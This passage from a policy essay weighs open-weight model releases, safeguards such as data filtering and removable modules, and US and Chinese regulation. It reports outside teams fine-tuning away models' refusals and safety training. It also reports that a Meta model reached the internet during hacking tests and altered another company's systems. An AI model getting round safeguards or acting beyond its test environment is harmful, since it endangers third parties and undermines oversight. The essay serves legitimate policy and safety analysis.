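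Willison's *Open letters about AI development* lists Amazon among the signatories of the July letter. In December, Amazon released Ergo and pitched it as an American alternative to Chinese models, The Rundown AI reported. On Amazon's own coding test, Ergo passed 65 percent of tasks at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85 percent. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests. Kimi also scored higher on Raschka's general index, so Ergo probably gave China's military no new general ability.

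None of these three companies has published a model that led the frontier. Their caution could reflect concern about misuse or rivals, but it also suits their business. A company can charge a high price for access to a leading model, and it loses less revenue by publishing a model when customers can already get an equally good one elsewhere.

### American companies that use Chinese models

American companies have been adopting Chinese open models because they are cheap and easy to customise, and they work well. The November report by two House committees describes their use by Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which owns the programming tool Cursor. These companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). The committees say startups and Fortune 500 companies are also adopting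 Chinese models.

The committees fear that Chinese models, like Huawei's network equipment, will become too widespread to remove quickly or cheaply. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Smalley that China is deliberately making other countries dependent on its open models because it is weaker at the frontier. Montgomery expects companies and utilities to keep choosing the cheaper product and ignoring the security risk.

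The Huawei comparison probably makes switching models seem harder than it is. Engineers had to remove Huawei's equipment from sites across the country, whereas a company can replace a model by installing another, though it may have to repeat its fine-tuning and testing.

But companies do depend on China for the next version. If Chinese developers stopped publishing, which R Street thinks is possible, existing copies would keep working but fall further behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro was two months behind the frontier when Moonshot released its weights. A company still using it a year later would be 14 months behind, and if no American open model had caught up, the company would have to pay for a closed one.

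Opponents of restrictions reply that limiting American models deepens this dependence. R Street points to June 2026, when the Commerce Department's order took Anthropic's two most advanced models offline worldwide for 18 days. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 within days of the order, and its founder lamented the "sudden restriction of certain frontier models". R Street argues that a developer in Jakarta or Nairobi will not wait for Washington to settle its policy, or rely on a model that the US government can turn off. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) also expects people to adopt the best models wherever they come from. It compares a ban on Chinese models to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it says raised prices in the US while Chinese manufacturers came to dominate markets abroad.

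Restrictions may push users towards Chinese models, but neither piece measures how many would switch. Z.ai must have nearly finished GLM-5.2 before the June order, so the order gave the company publicity and perhaps customers, but did not lead it to build the model.

The strength of the reply depends on which American model the government restricts. Restricting a model that trails Chinese open models keeps nothing from the PLA, and American developers may lose customers. If the model is at the frontier, a restriction could deny China about three months of progress, and about five months in hacking, which might be worth some lost business.

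This makes Zuckerberg's goal harder than it sounds. If an American developer publishes the world's most capable open model, China's military can download it too and gain any abilities that China's own best models lack. American developers could avoid this by competing on price, speed and support. A model that matched Kimi's abilities but cost less to run could win back companies like Airbnb without giving China's military any new abilities.

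## Ways to widen testing without giving rivals everything

A developer whose model is ahead of every open one has options between publishing the weights at once and keeping outsiders away. It can hold the weights back for a while, let selected people use the model first, or publish a version that lacks the most dangerous abilities. Each option limits testers in some way, and most still help a rival considerably.

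| Measure | What outsiders can test | What a rival state receives |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Behaviour at first, everything once the weights are out | The whole model, later |
| Vetted partners | Whatever the developer invites them to test | Some answers, if it gets hold of a partner's account |
| Research access to a closed model | Potentially almost everything, with the developer's permission | Very little, if the servers are secure |
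| Leaving a dangerous subject out | Everything except that subject | A general model that it can try to teach the subject |
| Resistance to retraining | Everything, though retraining tests become harder to interpret | The whole model, with extra work to do |

### Publishing in stages

In a staged release, a developer widens access in steps and watches how people use the model before taking the next step. OpenAI released GPT-2 this way in 2019. It published the smallest of four versions in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, in November. Outsiders could study each version directly, but a small model is a poor guide to what a larger one can do. OpenAI also could not stop others from catching up. In August, two graduate students at Brown University published a model they had trained themselves that was as large as the full GPT-2.

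Z.ai released GLM-5.3 to successively wider groups of users. Vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings, then Z.ai widened access through its API, and it published the weights last, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August 2026, two weeks after the announcement. eWeek reports that Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, said that to his knowledge no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. The German site KIberblick notes that Z.ai admitted in its description of the model that its hacking abilities had grown faster than expected, most of all in the later stages of an attack.

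The delay does not seem to have produced strong safeguards, since Anthropic later got past them in most of its attempts. It also did not cover GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version with 320 billion weights, which Z.ai published while the full model's weights were still pending, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. It is unclear how well the smaller model can hack. Axios reports that Z.ai acknowledged it would have no control over how people changed or used GLM-5.3 after the release.

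A developer can learn more from delaying the release of a model's weights if it lets customers retrain the model on the developer's servers in the meantime. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer using this as a step towards open release would normally not restrict the customers' training examples, because it wants to see the misuse that open weights would bring. It can still close an account if it dislikes the results. But it would not see misuse by attackers who wait until the weights are released.

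Casper and colleagues also discuss ways to release a model without letting users download all of it. In a split deployment, users run some of the model's layers and the developer keeps the rest. Researchers can then examine the layers they hold, and a rival cannot run the model without the developer. But attackers can easily reconstruct the hidden part if it is small, and nobody knows how much harder this becomes when both the model and the hidden part are large. Split deployment is also slow, because the user's and developer's computers must exchange data for every token. If each exchange took 50 milliseconds, the exchanges would add 100 seconds to a 2,000-token answer.

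Another idea is to publish the model in encrypted form, so that it works only on requests the developer has encrypted. Existing methods can handle models with tens of millions of weights, but GLM-5.3 has 753 billion, roughly ten thousand times as many.

### Access for vetted partners

Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to vetted partners through Project Glasswing. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites Mythos as a model whose developer did not release it publicly because of its hacking ability.

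The partners used Mythos to look for flaws in software, so the programme widened testing of browsers and operating systems much more than testing of the model itself. Partners might notice and report odd behaviour, but people who only use a hosted model cannot retrain it or look inside it. A developer can also recruit partners to evaluate the model itself, as Z.ai did before publishing GLM-5.3.

A rival gets no weights from a programme like this. It can study the fixes that partners publish, which show roughly where the flaws were, and it can try to get in by setting up a front company or recruiting a partner's employee. Suppose each partner has a 0.5 percent chance per year of letting a rival use its account. With 20 partners, the chance of at least one such leak is about 10 percent a year. With 200 partners, roughly Glasswing's size, it is

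1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

A stolen login is less serious than it sounds, because the developer can monitor the answers a rival gets and cut them off. Still, the risk of theft explains why a developer that fears espionage gives access to only a few testers, which tends to leave out the volunteers who maintain small but widely used programs.

The head start that such a programme gives also ends once an open model catches up, as GLM-5.3 did with Mythos Preview.

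### Research access to closed models

Researchers who want to find faults in the model itself need more than a partner's account. In principle, they could run white-box tests through a service that keeps the weights on the developer's servers.

It is harder to build such a service than it sounds. Suppose a model has 80 layers and produces 8,192 numbers per layer for each token, stored at two bytes each. Recording all of them takes

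80 × 8,192 × 2 ≈ 1.3 million bytes

per token. A researcher who saved the activations for 1.2 million tokens, about a dozen long books, would take away 1.56 terabytes, as much data as Kimi K3's entire file of weights. A limit on outgoing traffic that was strict enough to stop a thief would therefore stop the researcher too. The developer could get round this by running the researcher's analysis on its own machines and sending back only the results, but then it would have to check the researcher's code.

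If the service works, it gives a rival very little, though researchers still need the developer's permission to use it.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* mentions another option, a controlled download for approved users. This would give researchers almost as much freedom as an open release. But every approved computer would hold a complete copy of the weights, and a foreign intelligence service would need to break into only the least protected one. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel expect that developers might one day limit some weights to verified users and approved purposes, which they say would need careful new design.

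### Leaving dangerous material out

A developer that wants anyone to be able to download its model can try to keep the model from ever learning the most dangerous subjects. In the best-known test of this approach, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. They trained some of the models on ordinary data and others on data from which they had removed material related to biological weapons.

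Their filter starts with a list of suspicious terms. It either drops any document containing at least two of them or sends it to a small language model that classifies it as dangerous or harmless. More than 90 percent of documents pass the first check, so filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing needed for training. The strictest version dropped every flagged document, about 8 percent of the main training data, including many harmless ones.

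O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with multiple-choice questions about biology that is relevant to weapons but harmless to publish. They first had to clean up the test, because always choosing the longest answer gave a score of 46 percent. On a version that never showed the options side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance, though their general knowledge was essentially unaffected.

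The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject by retraining them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models remained substantially resistant throughout. Earlier safeguards, which developers had added after training, failed within a few hundred steps.

This is a strong result against an amateur but a weaker one against a government, because someone with a laboratory's budget could continue the attack for far longer. The attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia chips and used only about one token for every 1,800 in the original training.

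Users can also get round the filter without retraining the model. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer before the question, the filtered models answered well. A user could do the same by connecting the model to a search tool. The team note that people who can find the right passage may not need much help from a model, which is fair for simple facts but less so for combining many papers into a plan. They also added a safeguard that disrupts the model's processing of harmful text. It helped with supplied passages, but none of their defences withstood retraining combined with supplied passages.

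OpenAI's less successful attempt to filter gpt-oss's training data may have removed too little. OpenAI reused a filter from GPT-4o for the most hazardous material and roughly halved several biology datasets. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared the model with OpenAI's o4-mini, which had similar general ability but was trained without halving the biology data, and found no clear difference in biology. Halving a dataset still leaves a model plenty to learn from, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of removing a subject completely.

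Filtering also suits biology better than hacking, because attackers and defenders of software need largely the same knowledge. Casper and colleagues call it an open question whether filtering can separate offensive from defensive knowledge. A model trained without hacking knowledge might be safer to publish, but Hugging Face could not have used it to investigate a break-in.

### Making a model hard to retrain

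Other researchers leave the training data alone and try to build safeguards that retraining cannot easily remove. Developers often report that these safeguards survive hostile training on thousands of examples, but Casper and colleagues find that the best last for only several hundred steps when other teams attack them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* cites work in which retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples undid leading methods for making a model forget. Users can also do this damage unintentionally. O'Brien and colleagues found that one such safeguard quickly stopped working after they retrained the model on ordinary encyclopedia text.

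A newer proposal tries to block the learning itself. Retraining computes the gradient of the model's error *L* on each batch of examples and moves the weights *w* a small step in the direction that reduces it:

*w* ← *w* − η∇*L*(*w*).

*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) describes a method meant to stop a model from learning a forbidden subject after release, rather than remove what it already knows. Before release, the model is trained towards a state where the gradient is close to zero for every text on that subject, so that further training on such texts barely moves the weights and the model learns nothing. Penalising the gradients directly would take a lot of computation, because it means computing gradients of gradients, so the method controls the model's activations instead. But someone who has the weights can also alter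 the network, for instance by adding new layers that this training never covered. Given the record of earlier methods, there is good reason to wait for hostile tests by outsiders before relying on this one.

A safeguard that blocked retraining would also create a problem for honest testers, who retrain models to discover what they can do. If an attempt failed, the safeguard might have blocked it, so the failure wouldn't prove that the model lacked the ability.

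### Modules that a developer can remove

Filtering has a commercial drawback because the developer also loses the model's knowledge of the dangerous subject. A company that wants a complete model for vetted biologists and a safer one for the public has to train two. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, propose a way to get both from one training run. Most of the team work at the software company AE Studio, and two are at Anthropic.

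They add several small modules to each layer of the network, one for each sensitive subject. The layer's output is

*h*ₒᵤₜ = Σ *m*ᵢ *E*ᵢ(*h*ᵢₙ),

where *E*₁ is the main part of the layer, the other *E*ᵢ are the modules, and each *m*ᵢ is 1 if that part is switched on and 0 if it is off. Virology text always trains the virology module, but trains the rest of the network only some of the time. Most of the specialised knowledge therefore collects in the module. The developer can leave it on for a trusted hospital and delete it from the files before publishing them.

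Roland and colleagues tested this on a model with 800 million weights and four removable modules, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. With a module removed, the model did about as badly on that subject as a model trained on data with the subject filtered out, and it kept its other abilities. Since each module can be kept or removed separately, one training run produces 16 possible versions of the model.

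The method clearly outperformed filtering when the team labelled only half of the training data by subject, which is closer to what a developer faces with text from the internet. The team scored each model by the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same skill at predicting text on the removed subject. The modular model scored 0.60 and the filtered one 0.85, where lower means better removal. A filter misses unlabelled virology papers, so the whole network learns from them, whereas the modular model seems to store most of what it learns from them in its virology module. A score of 0.60 does not mean that 60 percent of the dangerous knowledge survived, because much of the skill of predicting a virology paper comes from knowing English.

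Removal worked better in larger models, but the largest the team trained had 5 billion weights, and Kimi K3 is 560 times that size. The team also used only about half a million tokens when trying to restore the missing knowledge, some 600 times fewer than O'Brien and colleagues used. They do not know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The method is promising for future releases, but it cannot justify one until someone tries it on a leading model.

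### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

None of these safeguards is reliable enough to trust without testing, so a developer needs to know what a hostile user could turn the model into. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI asked before the August 2025 release whether an attacker could retrain the model to reach the company's "High" level of danger in biology, chemistry or hacking. In biology, "High" means giving a novice meaningful help to create a known biological threat. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

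Wallace and colleagues took the role of an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and at least a million dollars for computing, but without the means to train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. They first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with requests it would normally refuse. Refusals fell to nearly zero and its general abilities stayed intact. They then trained one version on biology problems, giving it a web browser, and another on 264 hacking puzzles.

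The biology version improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused requests. It beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on one of four internal tests and did worse on the other three. It could not match human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. In outside tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser.

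The hacking version hardly improved. Like o3, it failed on every simulated network unless it had hints. Most of its failures came from bad time management, trouble with tools and stopping too early, which more hacking puzzles did not fix. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75 percent of them. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

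OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the "High" level and might add a little to the biological abilities of open models. The conclusion looks reasonable for that model at that time. The test has several weaknesses, most of which Wallace and colleagues acknowledge. They used a fairly small set of training problems and simple tools, and did not put back the dangerous documents that the filter had removed. They also compared the retrained gpt-oss with other open models that they had not retrained, so those models may have been more dangerous than they appeared. In that case, gpt-oss would add less risk than the test suggests.

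Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI measured the release against a baseline that keeps changing, used its own internal framework and had no outside oversight. SecureBio's part in the tests slightly addresses these objections, but OpenAI still made the release decision alone. Özcan and colleagues add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable tests.

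A result like this also goes out of date quickly. Less than a year later, Kimi K3 broke into a simulated company network by itself in one of ten attempts. The simulations differed, so the scores are not comparable, but a developer deciding on a release in 2026 could not rely on the 2025 finding about open models and hacking.

### What the 2026 frameworks would require

Concordia AI and Z.ai want retraining tests to become routine. Their framework extends a more general one by Concordia and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which sets "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" for early warnings. Both frameworks are voluntary, and governments would have to decide whether to make testing mandatory.

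Before training, a developer following the open-weight framework would decide what data to leave out and estimate how much more dangerous the model would become without its safeguards. Before release, it would retrain and modify the model to look for the worst case, give auditors full access to the weights, and compare the model with existing alternatives. If it later changed the training data or gave the model new tools, it would repeat the affected tests. A model ahead of the closed frontier would get the most intensive scrutiny, including an outside audit, while one well behind would need only simple checks.

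The results place the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the developer can publish the weights because even a version without safeguards would be acceptable. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts or stages the release, and in the red zone, the developer suspends it. The boundaries are set lower than for closed models because the developer cannot step in after publication.

The framework gives no formula for where those boundaries lie. Developers have to make an overall judgement, weighing the model's abilities, and who might use it and where, against how well society could cope. Two honest developers could easily put the same model in different zones. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) had already observed that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous.

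The framework also needs a clearer rule for when a yellow model becomes green. GLM-5.3 is the framework's example of a careful, staged release, but the model was no worse at hacking on 28 August than on 14 August. A delay makes a yellow model green only if the safeguards improve or the people it might harm become better prepared in the meantime. Two weeks is rarely enough time for people to prepare, and the safeguards evidently did not improve much.

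### A state with its own developers

Zhang argues that testers often don't make clear which attacker they have in mind, and wants them to specify the attacker's skills, knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before testing. The choice of attacker greatly affects how to read the results above. OpenAI assumed an attacker who could not build a model like gpt-oss, so its test excluded China by definition. O'Brien and colleagues tested an attack that a student could afford. The Chinese government can draw on experienced AI developers, weapons scientists and secret data, and can keep a retrained model to itself.

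Even extensive testing may not show what a state could do with a model. Zhang reports that in February 2026, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Because the model was closed, Anthropic could at least monitor how customers used it.

The larger problem is that none of these safeguards would stop most military uses. The People's Liberation Army has sought models to translate documents, write code and support command decisions. Filtering out virology would not affect these abilities, and no developer could remove them without ruining the product. Measures built into the weights can reduce the danger from a small group that wants a biological weapon, but a rival army could still use nearly everything it wanted from the model.

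Delaying publication is the only meaningful way left for a developer to limit what a rival state gains from an open model. Each month that an American developer waits before publishing a frontier model cuts China's gain by about a month, until there is no gain left. China has recently lagged by about three months in general ability and five in hacking, so a two-week delay like Z.ai's would still let it gain about two and a half months in general ability and four and a half in hacking. A five-month delay would give it almost nothing new in either, provided its developers kept up their pace and nobody stole the weights first. Outsiders would need the developer's permission for any deeper testing during those five months, so the delay would be much easier to justify if the developer opened its servers to researchers from the start.

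## What governments can restrict

Developers have no duty to wait five months, or even two weeks, before publishing a frontier model. Only a government could impose such a delay. So far American officials have restricted only models whose weights were never public. Chinese officials have drafted rules that would require developers to get a licence before publishing their strongest models, but they would grant it almost automatically.

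### Before and after publication

The US Commerce Department can require a company to get a licence before it sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export. But these rules generally do not cover anything its owner has already published, meaning made available to the public without restriction. For example, an American physicist does not need a licence to discuss a published article with a colleague in Beijing.

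The exclusion makes sense for a journal article, because foreigners can read it anyway, but it also lets a developer end the government's control over a model by uploading its weights. According to Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, two Chinese legal scholars, Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei, argued in June 2026 that posting weights on a site like Hugging Face still counts as publication under American law. The scholars concluded that Chinese models can therefore spread worldwide and that American regulators will struggle to block them.

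Congress could narrow the exclusion, but that would not bring back files that people already have. Suppose 5,000 people hold complete copies of a model when a government orders them to delete it, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing it anyway. The chance that nobody does is

0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007,

or less than 1 percent. Some developers also choose channels that are hard to close. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, gives the example of Mistral, which released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent. Users of BitTorrent send pieces of a file directly to one another, so there is no central server for a court to shut down.

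Governments can still put pressure on the companies that people need to run a large model. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can work even after publication if officials apply them at the right chokepoints. A model's size creates one such chokepoint because, as NTIA observes, people are more likely to run large models in commercial data centres, which legal orders can reach. A petty criminal who wanted to use Kimi K3 would have to rent at least twenty advanced chips. This would not hold back a state with its own data centres or a criminal content with a smaller model.

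### American policy from 2024 to 2026

President Biden ordered the NTIA report in October 2023, and the agency published it in July 2024 after receiving 332 public comments. The agency found too little evidence either to justify restricting open models or to rule out restrictions permanently. It advised the government to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and restrict access if the risks grew. It also recommended tracking how far open models lag behind closed ones, which CAISI now does.

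Monitoring does not hinder outside testers, and NTIA wanted the government to support their research. But monitoring does not stop anyone from misusing a model, and NTIA acknowledged that evidence of a danger might appear only after somebody had developed or released a model that posed it. Finding out after release is too late for an open model, so NTIA's advice works only if testers examine the strongest models before publication. NTIA suggested that the government might have to compel audits.

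In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Most of it concerned chips, but it also required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, to any country. The rule exempted published weights because the Commerce Department judged that their benefits outweighed their risks at the time. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, since controlling them would have achieved little.

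*The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls this exemption a contradiction, because the government had spent three years building controls against China and then left most open-source development outside them. The exemption was easier to defend in early 2025, when no open model led the field, than it would be for a leading model today. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before it would have taken effect, and Cheung and Wang report that nothing has replaced it. The rule would have stopped a law-abiding developer from storing its best weights on a server in a restricted country, which might have made theft harder, but the People's Liberation Army (PLA) could still have downloaded Llama. Some foreign researchers would also have needed a licence to hold a closed model's weights for testing.

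The White House went further towards openness in *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025). It let developers decide whether to publish weights, and placed no limit on what a rival or a criminal could download. It said open models had strategic value because other countries might adopt them as standards. It also proposed giving startups and academics better access to computing power, which many outside testers lack, and asked CAISI to evaluate Chinese models.

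The June 2026 directive was much stricter but applied to a closed developer. Khawam explains that the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all its customers, including Americans. The legal basis is open to dispute because a customer who sends questions to a hosted model never receives the weights.

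While the models were offline, a rival army that had been using them through false accounts would have lost its access, but it could still run open models, and so could criminals. Paying customers lost the most, along with legitimate testers and defenders. The department had restricted models that Anthropic could monitor and withdraw, but it had no similar power over the open model that Z.ai released a few days later. An article in Lawfare criticised the directive's assumption that the United States can stay ahead by denying its best models to rivals. That criticism is fair when the rival has an open model of similar ability, but the two Anthropic models were well ahead of anything a rival could download.

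A June executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The administration has disclosed little about it. MacCarthy (2026) reports in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the review apparently leaves out both American and Chinese open models. He calls the review voluntary in name only, because a company that refuses to cooperate risks export controls. The White House reportedly planned to add the most capable open models later.

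As MacCarthy describes it, the review covers models that developers can still repair or withdraw after release, and omits those they cannot. A mistake about an open model is harder to correct, so if the government can review only some models, it has more reason to start with the open ones.

### What the First Amendment may forbid

A law requiring American developers to get permission before publishing weights would face a constitutional challenge. The First Amendment protects freedom of speech, and American courts are especially suspicious of a "prior restraint", which blocks publication in advance instead of punishing it afterwards.

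The closest precedents concern encryption. In the 1990s the US government treated posting strong encryption code on the internet as an export that needed a licence. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued for the right to publish an encryption program. A federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, but it withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. In 2000 another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that source code is protected speech, though the government may have more freedom to regulate what the code does. The Supreme Court has never settled how far the Constitution protects source code.

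Rozenshtein (2024) points out in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that people use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights mainly give instructions to a machine. A programmer can learn a method by reading code, but not by reading trillions of numbers. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, also think that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Even so, they classify a restriction on open release as a prior restraint, so a regulator could not assume that courts would uphold it.

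Another article in Lawfare takes the opposite view, arguing that language models are models of human expression and have a clear claim to count as "pure speech". Courts would then apply strict scrutiny, under which the government must show that a law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a position between the two. It argues that a chatbot's opinions are not a message from one person to another, since the developer may disagree with them, but that some laws on AI could still violate the First Amendment.

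Rozenshtein's distinction is persuasive for a company that publishes weights so that customers can run them. It is less persuasive for a researcher who publishes an altered model so that others can check a result, because those weights are part of the evidence for a scientific claim. A licensing law without a research exception might therefore be hardest to defend in court in the cases where it does the most harm to outside testers.

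In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) accepts that the status of weights is unclear but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system. The Supreme Court set out such protections in 1965, when it required film censors to decide quickly, go to court to block a film, and carry the burden of proof. A similar system for AI might give officials a few weeks to test a model and require them to show a judge that the model could, for instance, help a novice build a biological weapon. Courts would probably accept this more readily than a rule about the opinions a model expresses.

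A ban on Chinese models would raise a further problem because Americans have a First Amendment right to receive information from abroad, even from a company like Beijing's Moonshot that has no First Amendment rights itself. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office delivered foreign communist propaganda only to people who asked for it. In January 2025 the court upheld a law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose its American market, mainly because the app could collect Americans' data for China. That reasoning applies less to an open model, since a company that runs the weights on its own servers need not send any data to China.

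### Proposals to restrict Chinese models

Cheung and Wang report that by July 2026 people in Washington were discussing labels showing where a model came from and a ban on open models from certain countries. According to MacCarthy, some administration officials suggested restricting Chinese models in retaliation for alleged distillation. Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association campaigned against the idea, and CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* describes the industry's July letter as a rejection of a ban. In August a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) took the other side, arguing that the Chinese military's use of these models threatened Americans and that the models' popularity with American companies was displacing American open-source developers.

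In November, the House Homeland Security Committee and the other House committee that investigated Chinese models made five groups of recommendations: building an American alternative, finding out where Chinese models are running, sharing information about threats, penalizing illicit extraction, and setting durable rules with allies. A general ban was still hypothetical. That month, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) asked in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. Z.ai is already on the Commerce Department's Entity List under its Chinese name, Zhipu, but that list limits what Americans may send to a company and does not restrict downloads from it.

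None of these measures would stop the PLA from using Chinese models. The table compares their likely effects with those of licensing American releases, assuming officials enforce each measure reasonably well.

| Measure | Rival military | Criminals | Law-abiding firms | Outside testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on Chinese models in the United States | No effect on the PLA | Some inconvenience | Must switch to another model | Need an exemption to run the weights |
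| Labels and records of which Chinese models are in use | No effect | No effect | More paperwork | Can trace a fault to more of the products that contain it |
| An American alternative | Gains only if the model beats its own | Gain if it is the best open model | Get another choice | Get another model to take apart |
| Licence to publish a frontier American model | Loses the months by which the model leads its own | Must wait for another open model of equal ability | Must pay for a hosted service | Need the developer's permission for deep tests |

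The main dispute is over how much a ban would inconvenience criminals. MacCarthy quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who says that published weights spread worldwide within minutes, so a ban would stop legitimate American companies and researchers while bad actors abroad downloaded the files anyway. MacCarthy replies that most people get weights from a platform like Hugging Face or run them on servers owned by Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which American law can reach. He says a ban would drive dangerous models underground, as bans have done with stolen credit cards. He also compares a ban to gun control, which has improved public safety in many countries even though some criminals still have guns.

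MacCarthy is right that a ban can reduce access without ending it, and the cost of running the largest models supports his argument. But his comparison with guns makes the argument look stronger than it is, because copying a model takes only a disk, while each extra gun has to be manufactured or smuggled. Foreign companies can also host the weights. A ban would have the least effect on the attackers who worry governments most, including the North Korean hackers who already run models offline. MacCarthy himself calls a general ban on open models a terrible idea, and wants one only for models that fail a safety test.

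Other critics worry about how restrictions would affect American developers. An article in Just Security argues that export controls on open models would force developers to check the identity of everyone who downloads them, which would end open access and do little about misuse in the United States. Another Just Security article, from August 2026, raises R Street's concern that restrictions would send users to Chinese models. That risk is easier to justify for a frontier model, because releasing it openly would give China something new. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that the United States should abandon export controls that don't achieve their aims and keep a mix of open and closed models, so that defensive tools can spread widely.

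### Compulsory testing

If governments required every capable model to be tested before release, they would not have to decide by nationality which ones to restrict. MacCarthy wants Congress to make the administration's review permanent and compulsory, and to include open models. One of his examples is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model. During hacking tests, a mistake by the contractor running them let the model reach the internet, and it altered another company's systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August, about four weeks after it began selling access to the model. At the time, it was planning to publish the weights of version 1.2. MacCarthy sees no reason why publishing the weights should exempt the newer model from the tests the older one had to pass.

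It would be better for the government to remove an open model's safeguards before testing it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and judge the model by what it can do without them. The usual objection to testing the safeguards is that users can remove them. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese model without safeguards how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and the model answered, though this shows only that it would answer such a question. MacCarthy responds that people can get round the safeguards on closed models too. This only partly answers the objection, because the developer of a closed model can still ban the user.

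Testing can keep a dangerous model from criminals and rival armies only if officials can stop the release of a model that fails. American officials could block an American developer's model before publication, if the courts allowed it, but they could only threaten a Chinese developer's access to the American market. That threat has some force because companies like Moonshot want licence fees from the large businesses that host their models. MacCarthy hopes the threat can be used in the AI safety talks that the American and Chinese governments planned to start in September. He thinks the two governments could cooperate on narrow technical dangers such as biological weapons, as they already do against online scams.

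Compulsory testing would hinder outside testers little and might help them. If the government published its methods and results, outsiders could check them against the weights of any model that passed. If it kept them secret, as it has those of the voluntary review, outsiders would learn only that a model had been approved.

### Openness and control in China

The First Amendment does not constrain China's government. Webster (2026) says in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that it can certainly stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, and infers that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. They had several reasons to allow the releases. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told investors in May that China had only 5 percent of America's computing power and was two years behind as a result. Cheung and Wang argue that open release partly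 makes up for this, because developers around the world improve the models and Chinese chipmakers can adapt their hardware to them. Open weights also let China's government, banks and armed forces run models offline.

A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing model weights changes little for China's security. The engineer argued that few actors have enough computing power to threaten China with the largest models, and that the United States, which does, already has better ones. This argument is reasonable for the American military, but it leaves out smaller attackers, who can do a lot of damage with a few rented servers, as they did to the South Korean banks.

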